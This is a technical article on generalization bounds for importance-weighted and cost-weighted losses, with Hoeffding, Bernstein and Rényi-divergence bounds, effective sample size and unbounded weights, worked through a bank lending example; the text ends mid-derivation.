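# Generalization bounds for importance-weighted and cost-weighted losses

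## What a weighted loss is and what a generalization bound promises

In machine learning, a training procedure usually picks the model with the smallest average error on a set of examples. Importance weighting and cost weighting multiply the error on each example by a number, so that some examples count more than others in that average. People use importance weights when the examples come from a different population than the one the model will be used on, and cost weights when some mistakes are more harmful than others. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far the average on the training examples can be from the average over the whole population. Such theorems are standard for unweighted averages, but weights complicate them because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the sum, and the result then depends on whether those examples happened to be in the sample.

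Weighting comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using a sample from another. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied it to fitting statistical models in cases such as sample surveys. He showed that when the model family does not contain the true distribution, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the target density to the sampling density. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, observed that the technique sometimes fails in practice and proved guarantees for finite samples.

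### Risk, empirical risk and luck

Take a model h that maps an input x, say a loan application, to a prediction, say whether the applicant will repay. Learning theorists call h a hypothesis, and they call the set H of models that training can choose from the hypothesis class. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1; write L_h(x) for the loss of h on x. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk R(h) is the mean loss over the target distribution P, the distribution on which the model will be judged. With the 0–1 loss it is the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over m training examples:

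R̂(h) = (1/m) Σ L_h(xᵢ)

Suppose for now that the examples come independently from P itself, and that somebody fixed h before looking at them. The empirical risk is then an average of m independent numbers whose mean is R(h), and the law of large numbers guarantees that it converges to R(h) as m grows. That law is silent about the gap at any particular m, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out in their textbook. Hoeffding's inequality fills the hole. For independent numbers that lie between a and b, the probability that their average falls short of their mean by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²/(b − a)²). Set this equal to a small failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the result for a loss in [0,1] is that with probability at least 1 − δ

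R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

A two-sided bound uses 2/δ in place of 1/δ. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the one-sided margin is 0.0122, so if a model errs on 8% of the sample, the bound on its risk is about 9.2%. The probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails is at most 5%.

δ bounds the probability of drawing an unlucky training set, so the 95% refers to that draw and not to any single prediction. If many teams each collected their own 10,000 examples, at most about one in twenty would get an empirical risk more than 0.0122 below the true risk, and no team could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, stresses that such bounds hold for any distribution, at any sample size, and whether or not the class H contains a correct model.

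Training breaks one of the assumptions, though, because it chooses h by looking at the data. Sutherland (2025) explains in the course notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that the chosen model depends on every example in the sample, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent. Suppose 500 models guess at random on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each has a risk of exactly one half, yet the best scorer will typically get about 65 right. Its error rate on the test is then about 15 points below its true risk, more than the 12-point margin Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single fixed model at m = 100.

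The usual remedy is to ask for a guarantee that covers every model in H at once, so that it also covers whichever one training picks. For a finite class this takes only the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Allow each of the |H| models a failure probability of δ/|H|, and the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h in H together,

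R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

For the 500 guessers, the margin at m = 100 grows to 21 percentage points, which is enough to cover the part of the best guesser's score that is due to luck. At m = 10,000 it is 2.15 points for 500 models and 2.9 points for a million. The margin grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on the logarithm of that number, but it can still be large for a very large class. Sutherland considers a 100-megabyte neural network, which is small by current standards. There are 2 to the power of 800 million such networks, so ln|H| is about 554 million, and it takes about 28 billion examples to ensure, with a probability of only one half, that the trained network comes within 20 percentage points of the best one in the class.

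Much of that figure is an artefact of the union bound, which treats the errors of two networks as unrelated even if the networks differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter. Cortes and colleagues note that covering numbers, a finer measure of class size, can replace |H|. They count how many distinct models a class contains at a given resolution. Weights affect the bound through the range of the loss, not the size of the class, so a finite class is enough to show their effect.

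### Where the weights come from

Training examples often come from a source distribution Q that differs from P. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a bank, which learns about repayment only from the customers it lent to, and of a search company, which may know a good deal about users who clicked on an advertisement and little about the rest. Covariate shift is the case where the inputs follow different distributions under P and Q but the relation of label to input stays the same. For the bank, this means that the mix of applicants differs between the two populations, but an applicant with a given income and history is as likely to repay in one as in the other.

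Suppose that applicants without a credit history make up 1% of the bank's records and 10% of its future applicants, and that the distribution within each group is the same in both populations. A model errs on 40% of the applicants without a history and on 5% of the others. Its average error is 5.35% on the records and 8.5% on the future applicants. Collecting more records only gives a more precise estimate of the 5.35%. Mohri's lecture slides *Domain Adaptation* show that, for a loss in [0,1], the two risks differ by at most the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs. That sum is 0.18 here, against a true gap of about 0.03, and it does not shrink as the number of records m grows.

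The importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) removes the gap. It is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for applicants without a history and 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for the others. The proof that it works takes one line. Write E_Q for the mean under Q:

E_Q[w(x) L_h(x)] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · L_h(x) = Σ P(x) L_h(x) = R(h)

In the bank's case the sum is 0.01 × 10 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.085, which equals the target risk. Setting the loss to 1 everywhere in the same calculation gives the mean of w under Q, which is 1. The weighted empirical risk, R̂_w(h) = (1/m) Σ w(xᵢ) L_h(xᵢ), is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target risk, meaning that its average over all the training sets Q could produce is exactly R(h). The estimate from any one training set can still be far off.

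The proof requires two conditions. First, Q must give some probability to every input that has probability under P, because the proof divides by Q(x). If the bank never lent to anyone without a credit history, its records contain no such person, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data. Second, w must be known. Shalizi considers this unrealistic because estimating w is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard when the inputs have many dimensions.

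Cost weights account for some errors being more expensive than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a bank that must approve or refuse credit card transactions. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 cost. The 0–1 loss treats these errors as equal. Multiplying the loss on each example by a weight c, the cost of an error on that example, makes the average loss equal to the mean cost per transaction. This doesn't require P and Q to differ, although one can also interpret unequal costs as a shift towards a distribution in which the expensive cases are more common.

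A cost weight need not have mean 1, and its scale is arbitrary. Elkan notes that multiplying all the costs by the same positive constant leaves the best decisions unchanged. If the largest transaction is $2,000, then c runs up to 2,000 when the bank measures in dollars and up to 100 when it measures in units of $20, and the average cost changes by the same factor. The largest cost weight therefore means little unless it is compared with the average. For importance weights, the mean of 1 fixes the scale.

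### What the largest weight costs

Let M be the maximum weight, the largest value that the weight can take. If the loss lies in [0,1], the weighted loss lies in [0,M], and Hoeffding's inequality applies with a range of M in place of 1. For importance weights this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Cortes and colleagues prove the two-sided version as their first proposition, and a finite class adds ln|H| under the root as before. The margin differs from the unweighted one only by the factor M. Solving for the sample size gives m = M² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), so the same precision takes M² times as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave the proof of the same squared factor, for any loss with a wider range, as an exercise. The numbers for δ = 0.05 are below.

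| Maximum weight M | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a margin of 0.0122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0122 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.0245 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 100,000,000 |

The bound in the last row is useless at 10,000 examples, since a risk can never exceed 1. The row for M = 10 applies to the bank, whose weighted average estimates the right quantity, 8.5%. But the guarantee around that estimate is 12 points wide, while the plain average that the weights were meant to correct was off by about 3 points. For Sutherland's network, a maximum weight of 10 would raise the number of examples required from 28 billion to 2.8 trillion.

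This bound is probably looser than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted loss. It therefore has to hold even for a quantity that equals 0 half of the time and 10 the other half, which has the largest possible variance on [0,10]. An importance weight can't vary that much. Its mean is 1, so at most one source example in M can have weight M, which is one in ten for M = 10. In the bank's records it is one in a hundred, or about 100 of the 10,000.

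A second reason comes from an older method, von Neumann's rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with probability w(x)/M and discards the rest. The kept examples follow P exactly and need no weights. On average the method keeps only one example in M, which is why Cortes and colleagues call it wasteful. The bank would be left with about 1,000 examples, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 unweighted examples is 0.039. By this reckoning, discarding nine tenths of its data gives the bank a guarantee three times as tight as weighting all of it. It seems more likely that the inequality is a poor fit for weighted losses than that the discarded records were doing that much harm.

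The mismatch is worst when the weights have no maximum. Shalizi takes two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, Q centred at 0 and P centred at 0.05. They are nearly the same distribution, but the weight grows without limit as x increases, so M is infinite and Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee for any amount of data. Yet the weight doesn't reach 10 until about 46 standard deviations from the centre, farther out than any point in a sample that could be collected in practice, and the second moment of the weights, the mean of w² under Q, is barely above 1. This raises the question of whether a bound must depend on the largest weight when large weights are so rare.

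## Bounds from the second moment when the weights have a maximum

Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range of the weighted loss. Cortes and colleagues used it to prove a bound whose main term depends on the second moment of the weights. The bound also depends on the maximum weight M, but through a term that shrinks much faster as the sample grows.

### The second moment as a distance between P and Q

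The second moment of the weights also measures how far apart P and Q are. It belongs to a family of such measures that Alfréd Rényi introduced around 1960. For a positive number α other than 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)

The Rényi divergence of order α between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The larger the order, the more the divergence depends on the inputs where the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is largest. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) work out the most important orders in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the mean of log w under P. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the mean of w under P, and at order infinity it is the logarithm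 of the largest value of w.

Undoing the logarithm gives the exponentiated divergence d_α, which equals Σ P(x) · w(x)^(α−1) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At order infinity d_α is the maximum weight M. At order 2 it is the second moment, which takes one line to prove because one factor of Q(x) cancels:

E_Q[w²] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))² = Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) = d2

The mean of w under Q is 1, so the variance of w is d2 − 1. Statisticians call this the chi-square distance (*Rényi Divergence and Majorization*, 2010). In the bank's case, applicants without a credit history have weight 10 and make up 1% of the records, and the others have weight 0.91, so d2 = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.826 = 1.82. This is also the mean weight under P, 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 0.91.

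Since d2 is the mean weight under P, it is at most the maximum weight M. This is a special case of a general fact, restated in *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022), that the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order grows. d2 equals M only if every input that P can produce has the same weight, which means that P is Q restricted to some part of the inputs.

Otherwise d2 can be far smaller than M. Suppose the bank's two populations differ in ten independent yes-or-no traits, each found in 1% of the records and 10% of future applicants. Rényi divergences add across independent components, so their exponentials multiply. M is then 10 to the power of 10, or ten billion, while d2 is 1.82 to the power of 10, or about 395. Only an applicant with all ten traits would have the maximum weight, and such an applicant would appear about once in 10²⁰ draws from Q.

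Mansour and colleagues used the same family to bound the risk when nobody corrects for a shift. For a loss in [0,1] and order 2, their lemma implies that the risk under P is at most √(d2 × the risk under Q). The bank's model has a risk of 5.35% on the records, so the bound on its risk for future applicants is √(1.82 × 0.0535), or about 31%, while the true risk is 8.5%. More records don't tighten this bound, but they do make a weighted average more precise.

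### Deriving the bound

Take a single model h that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Each training example contributes the number w(x)L_h(x), whose mean under Q is R(h). Its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

σ² = E_Q[w² L_h²] − R(h)²

The variance of w(x)L_h(x) is at most the mean of w(x)²L_h(x)². The loss is at most 1, so that mean is at most the mean of w(x)², which is d2. Since w(x)L_h(x) lies between 0 and M, it differs from its mean by at most M.

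Bernstein's inequality applies to independent draws of a quantity that has variance σ² and never strays farther than b from its mean. The probability that the average of m draws falls short of the mean by more than ε is at most

exp( −mε² / (2σ² + 2bε/3) )

When ε is small, the variance dominates the denominator and the probability falls off about as fast as it would for a normal distribution with variance σ²/m. The range b only matters for large deviations. Hoeffding's inequality has b² in the denominator for every ε, which makes it loose for weighted losses.

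Now set b = M, make the whole expression equal to δ and solve for ε. Taking logarithms gives a quadratic equation:

mε² − (2/3) M ln(1/δ) ε − 2σ² ln(1/δ) = 0

Its positive root is

ε = M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( M² ln²(1/δ)/(9m²) + 2σ² ln(1/δ)/m )

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so one can split the root into two pieces and merge the M piece with the term in front. Replacing σ² by d2 then gives the bound of Cortes and colleagues for one model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

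R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2 d2 ln(1/δ)/m )

The union bound extends this to a finite class H, as in the unweighted case, by adding ln|H| to ln(1/δ) in both places. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h in H together,

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(3m) + √( 2 d2 (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m )

As before, covering numbers can replace |H|.

The M term is larger than it has to be. The inequality only limits how far the risk can exceed the estimate, and R(h) − w(x)L_h(x) is never more than R(h), which is at most 1. A one-sided version of Bernstein's inequality requires only this upper limit, so 1 can replace M in that term. M is necessary for bounding the opposite error, where the estimate is much too high because the sample happened to include a very heavy example. For the bank, with the ten traits and 10,000 records, the M term alone would be about two million, while the version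 with 1 gives a margin of 0.49.

### What the second moment saves

The bank has m = 10,000 records, and δ is 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. The M term is 0.002 and the d2 term is 0.033, which add up to a margin of 0.035. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.122. For a class of a million models, the margin is 0.089, compared with 0.29 from Hoeffding's inequality.

The opposite extreme is a bank that will lend only to applicants without a credit history from now on. These applicants make up 1% of the records and have weight 100, while everyone else has weight 0, so d2 = 0.01 × 100² = 100. Here d2 equals M, so the second moment helps as little as possible. Hoeffding's margin is 1.22, which is too large to be useful. The Bernstein margin is 0.020 + 0.245, or about 0.265, which is poor but does rule something out. The table also includes a bank whose applicants stay the same, for comparison.

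| Future applicants | M | d2 | Hoeffding margin, m = 10,000 | Bernstein margin, m = 10,000 | Records for a margin of 0.0122, Hoeffding | Records for a margin of 0.0122, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the records | 1 | 1 | 0.0122 | 0.0247 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 10% without a history | 10 | 1.82 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 1,000,000 | 76,000 |
| All without a history | 100 | 100 | 1.22 | 0.265 | 100,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

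In the top row, where there are no weights, the new bound is twice as wide as Hoeffding's because it allows the loss a variance of up to 1, while a loss in [0,1] has a variance of at most 1/4. Leaving the M term aside, the Bernstein margin is smaller than Hoeffding's when d2 is below M²/4. Since d2 is at most M, this always holds when the maximum weight M is above 4.

If the M term is negligible, a margin of ε requires about 2 d2 ln(1/δ)/ε² examples. Weighting therefore multiplies the required sample size by d2, which is at most M, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a factor of M². Knowing only M is enough to get the factor M, because w² ≤ Mw and w has mean 1, so the variance is at most M. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) uses this step in a proof about weights capped at a threshold B, and the number of examples in its result grows with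 B rather than B².

With the second moment, the margin from weighting all the records is 0.035, slightly smaller than the 0.039 for the roughly 1,000 records that rejection sampling would keep. Rejection sampling therefore no longer appears to give the bank a tighter guarantee than weighting.

When all future applicants lack a credit history, rejection sampling keeps only the roughly 100 members of that group, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.122, less than half the margin from weighting. Part of the difference is slack in the bound, but part comes from extra variation in the weighted average, which divides the group's total loss by 100 however many of its members are in the sample. The number of members typically varies by about ten from one sample to the next.

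### Models that make few mistakes

Replacing the loss by 1 everywhere, as the derivation does, is wasteful for a good model, whose loss is zero on most inputs. Cortes and colleagues prove a sharper lemma that uses the risk itself. For any order α above 1,

E_Q[w² L_h²] ≤ d_(α+1) · R(h)^(1 − 1/α)

The proof begins by cancelling one factor of Q, so that the left side becomes Σ P(x) w(x) L_h(x)². Hölder's inequality, a generalization of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then separates the weights from the loss:

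Σ P w L_h² ≤ ( Σ P w^α )^(1/α) · ( Σ P L_h^(2α/(α−1)) )^(1 − 1/α)

The factor with the weights is d_(α+1) by definition. In the other factor, the loss is between 0 and 1, so raising it to the power 2α/(α − 1), which is greater than 1, cannot increase it. The sum in that factor is therefore at most Σ P L_h, which is R(h).

At α = 1 the power of R(h) is zero and the lemma reduces to the old limit, d2. As α grows without limit, d_(α+1) approaches M, because the Rényi divergence is continuous in its order wherever it is finite (*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) has the proof), and the limit becomes M · R(h). One can also get this directly: w² L_h² is at most M · w · L_h, and the mean of w · L_h is R(h). Which order gives the smallest limit depends on the risk. For the bank's weights the limits on the second moment of the weighted loss are these:

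| Risk R(h) | α = 1, limit d2 | α = 2, limit d3 · √R(h) | α → ∞, limit M · R(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 0.085 | 1.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The true second moment of the bank model's weighted loss is 0.44 and the model's risk is 0.085, so even the tightest bound in that row is about twice the risk.

The risk now appears on both sides of the bound, but the inequality is quadratic in √R(h) and easy to solve. Suppose the weighted average on the 10,000 records is 0.085. The limit M · R(h) then gives R(h) ≤ 0.113, a margin of 0.028, compared with 0.035 from d2. The gain is much greater for a model with no errors on the records, whose risk is at most about 3.2 · M ln(1/δ)/m, or 0.0096. This bound shrinks in proportion to M/m rather than 1/√m.

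A direct calculation confirms that M/m is the right rate. A model with risk R(h) must fail on inputs with total probability at least R(h)/M under Q, and exactly R(h)/M if all its failures have the maximum weight. A sample of m examples misses all these inputs with probability at most about exp(−m R(h)/M). Setting this to δ = 0.05 gives R(h) = M ln(1/δ)/m, or 0.003 for the bank. So a model that fails on 3% of the applicants without a history, and on nobody else, has about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on the 10,000 examples, in which case no analysis of that sample could detect its failures.

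Unweighted learning has the same pattern. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove that the risk of every classifier in a class is at most

R̂(h) + 2√( R̂(h) · C/m ) + 4C/m

Here C is ln(4/δ) plus the logarithm of the number of distinct ways the class can label 2m points. The slow term disappears when the empirical risk is zero. They published full proofs because, by their account, earlier ones were incorrect or incomplete.

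Such fast rates are possible when the variance is at most a constant times the mean. A weighted loss with maximum M meets this condition with constant M. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) gets a fast rate for training on a weighted loss from a similar condition, which includes a small added error because the weights are estimates.

### Effective sample size

The second moment also determines the effective sample size, which is the number of examples from P itself that would give the same limit on the variance. The weighted average over m source examples has a variance of at most d2/m, and a plain average over n examples from P has a variance of at most 1/n, so the effective sample size is m/d2. It is 5,500 for the bank's 10,000 records, and 100 if all future applicants lack a credit history.

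People who use importance sampling usually compute a version from the sample, without knowing d2:

ESS = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* why the two versions agree. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by m² turns the numerator into the square of the average weight, which is close to 1, and the denominator into the average squared weight divided by m, which is close to d2/m. The ratio ranges from 1, when a single example carries all the weight, to m, when all the weights are the same. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so it also works for weights known only up to scale.

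The effective sample size, m/d2, depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every model, but the precision of the weighted estimate differs between models. The bank's model makes many of its errors on the heavily weighted applicants. The variance of its weighted loss is 0.434, and the variance of its plain loss under P is 0.078, so about 1,800 target examples would give the same precision as the 10,000 weighted records. That is a third of the effective sample size. If a model never erred on applicants without a history and erred on 5% of the others, the weighted records would give the same precision as about 11,000 target examples, which is more than their actual number. The ratio m/d2 is roughly right if the loss is unrelated to the weight, which is unlikely when the high-weight inputs are the ones the model has seen least.

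The effective sample size computed from the sample can also miss the problem it is meant to detect. Suppose the bank had only 100 records. With probability 0.37, none of them would belong to an applicant without a credit history. All the weights in the sample would then be 0.91 and the effective sample size would be 100, the maximum, but the weighted average would be around 0.045, half the true risk.

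Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves more generally that if the sample is smaller than roughly d2, then with probability at least one half either the average weight is noticeably above 1 or the sample gives a wrong estimate of d2. A large effective sample size is therefore weak evidence that the sample is big enough, unless there is another reason to believe that d2 is small compared with m.

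A sample much larger than d2 is enough to make the mean squared error small. For weights divided by their sum, Sanz-Alonso and Wang bound the mean squared error by 4 d2/m for any quantity between −1 and 1. They also show that, in certain limits as P and Q move apart, if the sample grows more slowly than d2, the error is large for some such quantity with probability approaching 1.

The effective sample size can become very small in high dimensions. With the ten traits, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 25. With twenty traits, d2 would be about 156,000, more than the number of records. Sanz-Alonso and Wang describe earlier work on what they call weight collapse, in which a single example ends up with nearly all of the total weight unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension.

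### A limit from below

A tighter proof removed the square of M, so one may ask whether an even better one could remove d2. Cortes and colleagues prove a lower bound that mostly rules this out. It has three conditions. The weights must have a maximum. The variance of the weights divided by M² must be at least 1/m, which for the bank means at least 123 records. And the class H must contain a model h₀ that is wrong on every input. Then, with at least some small constant probability that does not depend on P, Q or m, at least one model in H has a gap between its risk and its weighted empirical risk of

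√( (d2 − 1)/(4m) )

or more. The always-wrong model is the source of the gap. Its risk is exactly 1, and its weighted empirical risk is the average weight in the sample, which is 1 only on average. The variance of that average is (d2 − 1)/m, so the lower bound amounts to half a standard deviation. Sanz-Alonso uses the same example, a quantity that is constantly 1, to show that a small mean squared error requires a sample in proportion to d2 − 1.

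For the bank with 10,000 records, the gap is 0.0045. It occurs whenever the number of applicants without a credit history in the sample differs from 100 by five or more, which happens in about 65% of samples. The proof's lower bound on this probability is below 1%, so the theorem is very conservative about how often the gap appears. The Bernstein margin of 0.035 is about eight times as large as the gap, or about five times for a bank whose future applicants all lack a history. But both the margin and the gap contain the square root of d2/m or something close to it, and neither grows in proportion to M. Any guarantee that holds for all models in such a class at once must depend on d2, or at least d2 − 1, whatever inequality is used to prove it.

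The argument is also weak because it relies on the always-wrong model, which no sensible training procedure would choose. For a model with risk near zero, the bound with M · R(h) can fall well below the lower bound without contradiction, because the lower bound concerns the worst model in the class. Mean squared error is a demanding standard as well. Sanz-Alonso points out that it can be infinite for a method whose errors are small with overwhelming probability. He cites work by Chatterjee and Diaconis suggesting that, if the weights are concentrated enough, the sample size only has to exceed the exponential of the relative entropy. This exponential is never more than d2, and for the bank it is 1.16, while d2 is 1.82.

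The lower bound also applies only to the estimator that divides the weighted total by m. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would give the always-wrong model an estimate of exactly 1 in every sample. A lower bound that covers every possible estimator is called a minimax bound. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, by Metelli, Russo and Restelli, proves one for off-policy estimation, which is predicting how well one decision rule would do from data that a different rule collected.

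## Bounds when the weights have no maximum

The second-moment bounds assume that the weights have a maximum M, as does the lower bound that seemed to show that the second moment was unavoidable. But many ordinary pairs of distributions have no maximum weight. The 2010 paper by Cortes and colleagues shows this with normal distributions, for which the weight and its moments have simple formulas.

### Normal distributions

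Let P and Q be normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, and let r = σ_Q/σ_P. If x is the distance from the centre in units of σ_P, the weight is

w(x) = r · exp( (1/r² − 1) · x²/2 )

When r is above 1, the source is wider than the target, and the weight has its maximum, r, at the centre. When r is below 1, the weight grows without limit as x moves away from the centre, so M is infinite even if r is 0.99 and the two distributions are nearly the same. M is also infinite if they have the same spread but different centres, as in Shalizi's example. Two different normal distributions have a finite M only if Q is wider than P.

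The second moment is less demanding. Averaging w² under Q gives

d2 = r² / √(2r² − 1)

which is finite if r is above 1/√2, or about 0.707. It is 1.03 at r = 0.9 and 1.59 at r = 0.75. A modest value in one coordinate can still become very large in many, because the second moments of independent coordinates multiply. Over 20 coordinates with r = 0.75, d2 is about 10,800, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size below one.

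Cortes and colleagues ran a simulation on both sides of the 0.707 boundary. The target P was an even mixture of two normal distributions in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the source Q was a mixture centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside the unit circle around the origin were positive, and all others were negative. Training picked the line with the lowest weighted error among those tangent to the circle. At r = 0.75 the error fell quickly as the training set grew. At r = 0.3 it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and it varied a lot across the 40 runs. (The paper writes the ratio as both σ_Q/σ_P and σ_P/σ_Q, but its later discussion sets σ_Q to 0.3σ_P.) Half of P is centred at (0, 2), and a narrow Q rarely produces a point near there.

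They also give a one-dimensional example with σ_Q = 1 and σ_P = 10. Q covers only the middle of P. In a sample of 10,000 from Q, the farthest point is typically about 4 from the centre, and 69% of P lies farther out than that. That point has a weight of about 275, while a point at the centre has a weight of 0.1, so a few extreme examples strongly influence which model training selects.

### A single model, or finitely many

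For a single model, a missing maximum matters less than one might expect. The one-sided version of Bernstein's inequality, with 1 in place of M, limits how far the risk can exceed the weighted empirical risk however large the weights are. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2 ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2 d2 ln(1/δ)/m )

For r = 0.75, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.031. It rises to 0.074 for a class of a million models. The bound requires only that d2 be finite.

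The opposite error is harder to control, because one huge weight can push the average far above the risk. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, faced this problem in reinforcement learning, where they used data that an agent collected with one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how much reward another policy would earn. They wanted a lower limit on the reward, so an estimate that was too high was the danger. Requiring a finite M would have ruled out, for normal distributions, any new policy with more spread than the old one. They used Cantelli's inequality instead, which requires only a finite variance. For a function f with values between −1 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

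mean of f under P ≥ weighted average of f − √( (1 − δ) d2 / (δm) )

The drawback is that the margin depends on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). With the same numbers as before, it is a tolerable 0.055 at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 0.001 it is 0.40, compared with 0.047 from Bernstein's inequality. A union bound over a million models would make the margin too large to be useful.

Training needs this direction only for the best model in the class. To show that the trained model is nearly as good as the best one, we need two facts: the trained model's risk is not much above its estimate, and the best model's estimate is not much above its risk. The best model doesn't depend on the sample, so Cantelli's inequality has to hold only once.

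### Infinite classes and the pseudo-dimension

Most model classes are infinite, so the union bound needs a substitute for |H|. For classifiers with two labels, learning theorists count the distinct ways the class can label a given set of points. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines in the plane, because lines can produce all eight labelings of the corners of a triangle but cannot produce all sixteen labelings of any four points.

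The pseudo-dimension extends this idea to functions with numerical values, such as losses. Given k points, each with its own threshold, every function in the class produces a pattern, the set of points where its value exceeds the threshold. The pseudo-dimension p is the largest k for which some choice of points and thresholds makes all 2^k patterns possible. A class with pseudo-dimension p can produce at most (2em/p)^p patterns on 2m points. For p = 3 and m = 10,000, the bound is about 6 × 10¹², compared with 2^20,000 conceivable patterns, and its natural logarithm is only about 29.

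Weighting leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged even when it makes the loss unbounded, as proved in the 2010 paper. If w(x) is positive, then w(x)L_h(x) exceeds a threshold t exactly when L_h(x) exceeds t/w(x). The weighted losses can therefore shatter the same sets of points as the unweighted losses, with each threshold t replaced by t/w(x).

### A proof from tail probabilities

The 2010 paper used these facts to bound the risk for all models in a class at once, assuming only that d2 is finite. The 2013 paper by Cortes and colleagues fully proves the underlying result for unbounded losses, and each step of the proof shows what the second moment is for.

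Write Z for the weighted loss w(x)L_h(x). The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under its tail probabilities:

R(h) = E_Q[Z] = ∫₀^∞ Pr[Z > t] dt

For example, if Z is 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, Pr[Z > t] is 0.1 for t up to 3, and the area is 0.3. The weighted empirical risk has the same form, with the fraction F(t) of training examples for which Z > t in place of the probability. The gap between the two risks is therefore the area between the curves:

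R(h) − R̂_w(h) = ∫₀^∞ ( Pr[Z > t] − F(t) ) dt

Whether Z exceeds t is a yes-or-no question, so the original problem about an unbounded loss has become many problems about bounded ones. An ordinary generalization bound would limit the difference at every t by the same margin, but this doesn't help, because a constant margin has an infinite area over an infinite range. A relative deviation bound has a margin that shrinks with the probability itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all models h and all thresholds t together,

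Pr[Z > t] − F(t) ≤ ε · √Pr[Z > t], where ε = 2√(C/m) and C = p ln(2em/p) + ln(4/δ)

The square root is natural, since the frequency of an event with a small probability q varies by about √(q/m) from sample to sample.

The proof of the relative deviation bound compares the event's frequency in the sample with its frequency in an imaginary second sample of m examples, which removes the unknown probability. This works because the second frequency is at least the true probability more than a quarter of the time, provided that the true probability is above 1/m. Since both samples come from the same distribution, one can swap each example with its partner at random and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the effect of the swaps. Only pairs in which exactly one example exceeds the threshold contribute to the difference, and there are few of these when the event is rare. The 2m points allow only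 a limited number of patterns, so a union bound extends the result to all of them.

The last step is to add up the margins over t. The proof splits the thresholds at s/2 and s/(2ε), where s² is the mean of Z² and is at most d2.

Below s/2, the probability is at most 1, so this part contributes at most εs/2.

Between the two cut-offs, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the probabilities from the length of the range:

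∫ √Pr[Z > t] dt ≤ √( ∫ 2t · Pr[Z > t] dt ) · √( ∫ dt/(2t) )

The first integral on the right is at most s², because integrating 2t · Pr[Z > t] over all t gives the mean of Z². The second is ½ ln(1/ε).

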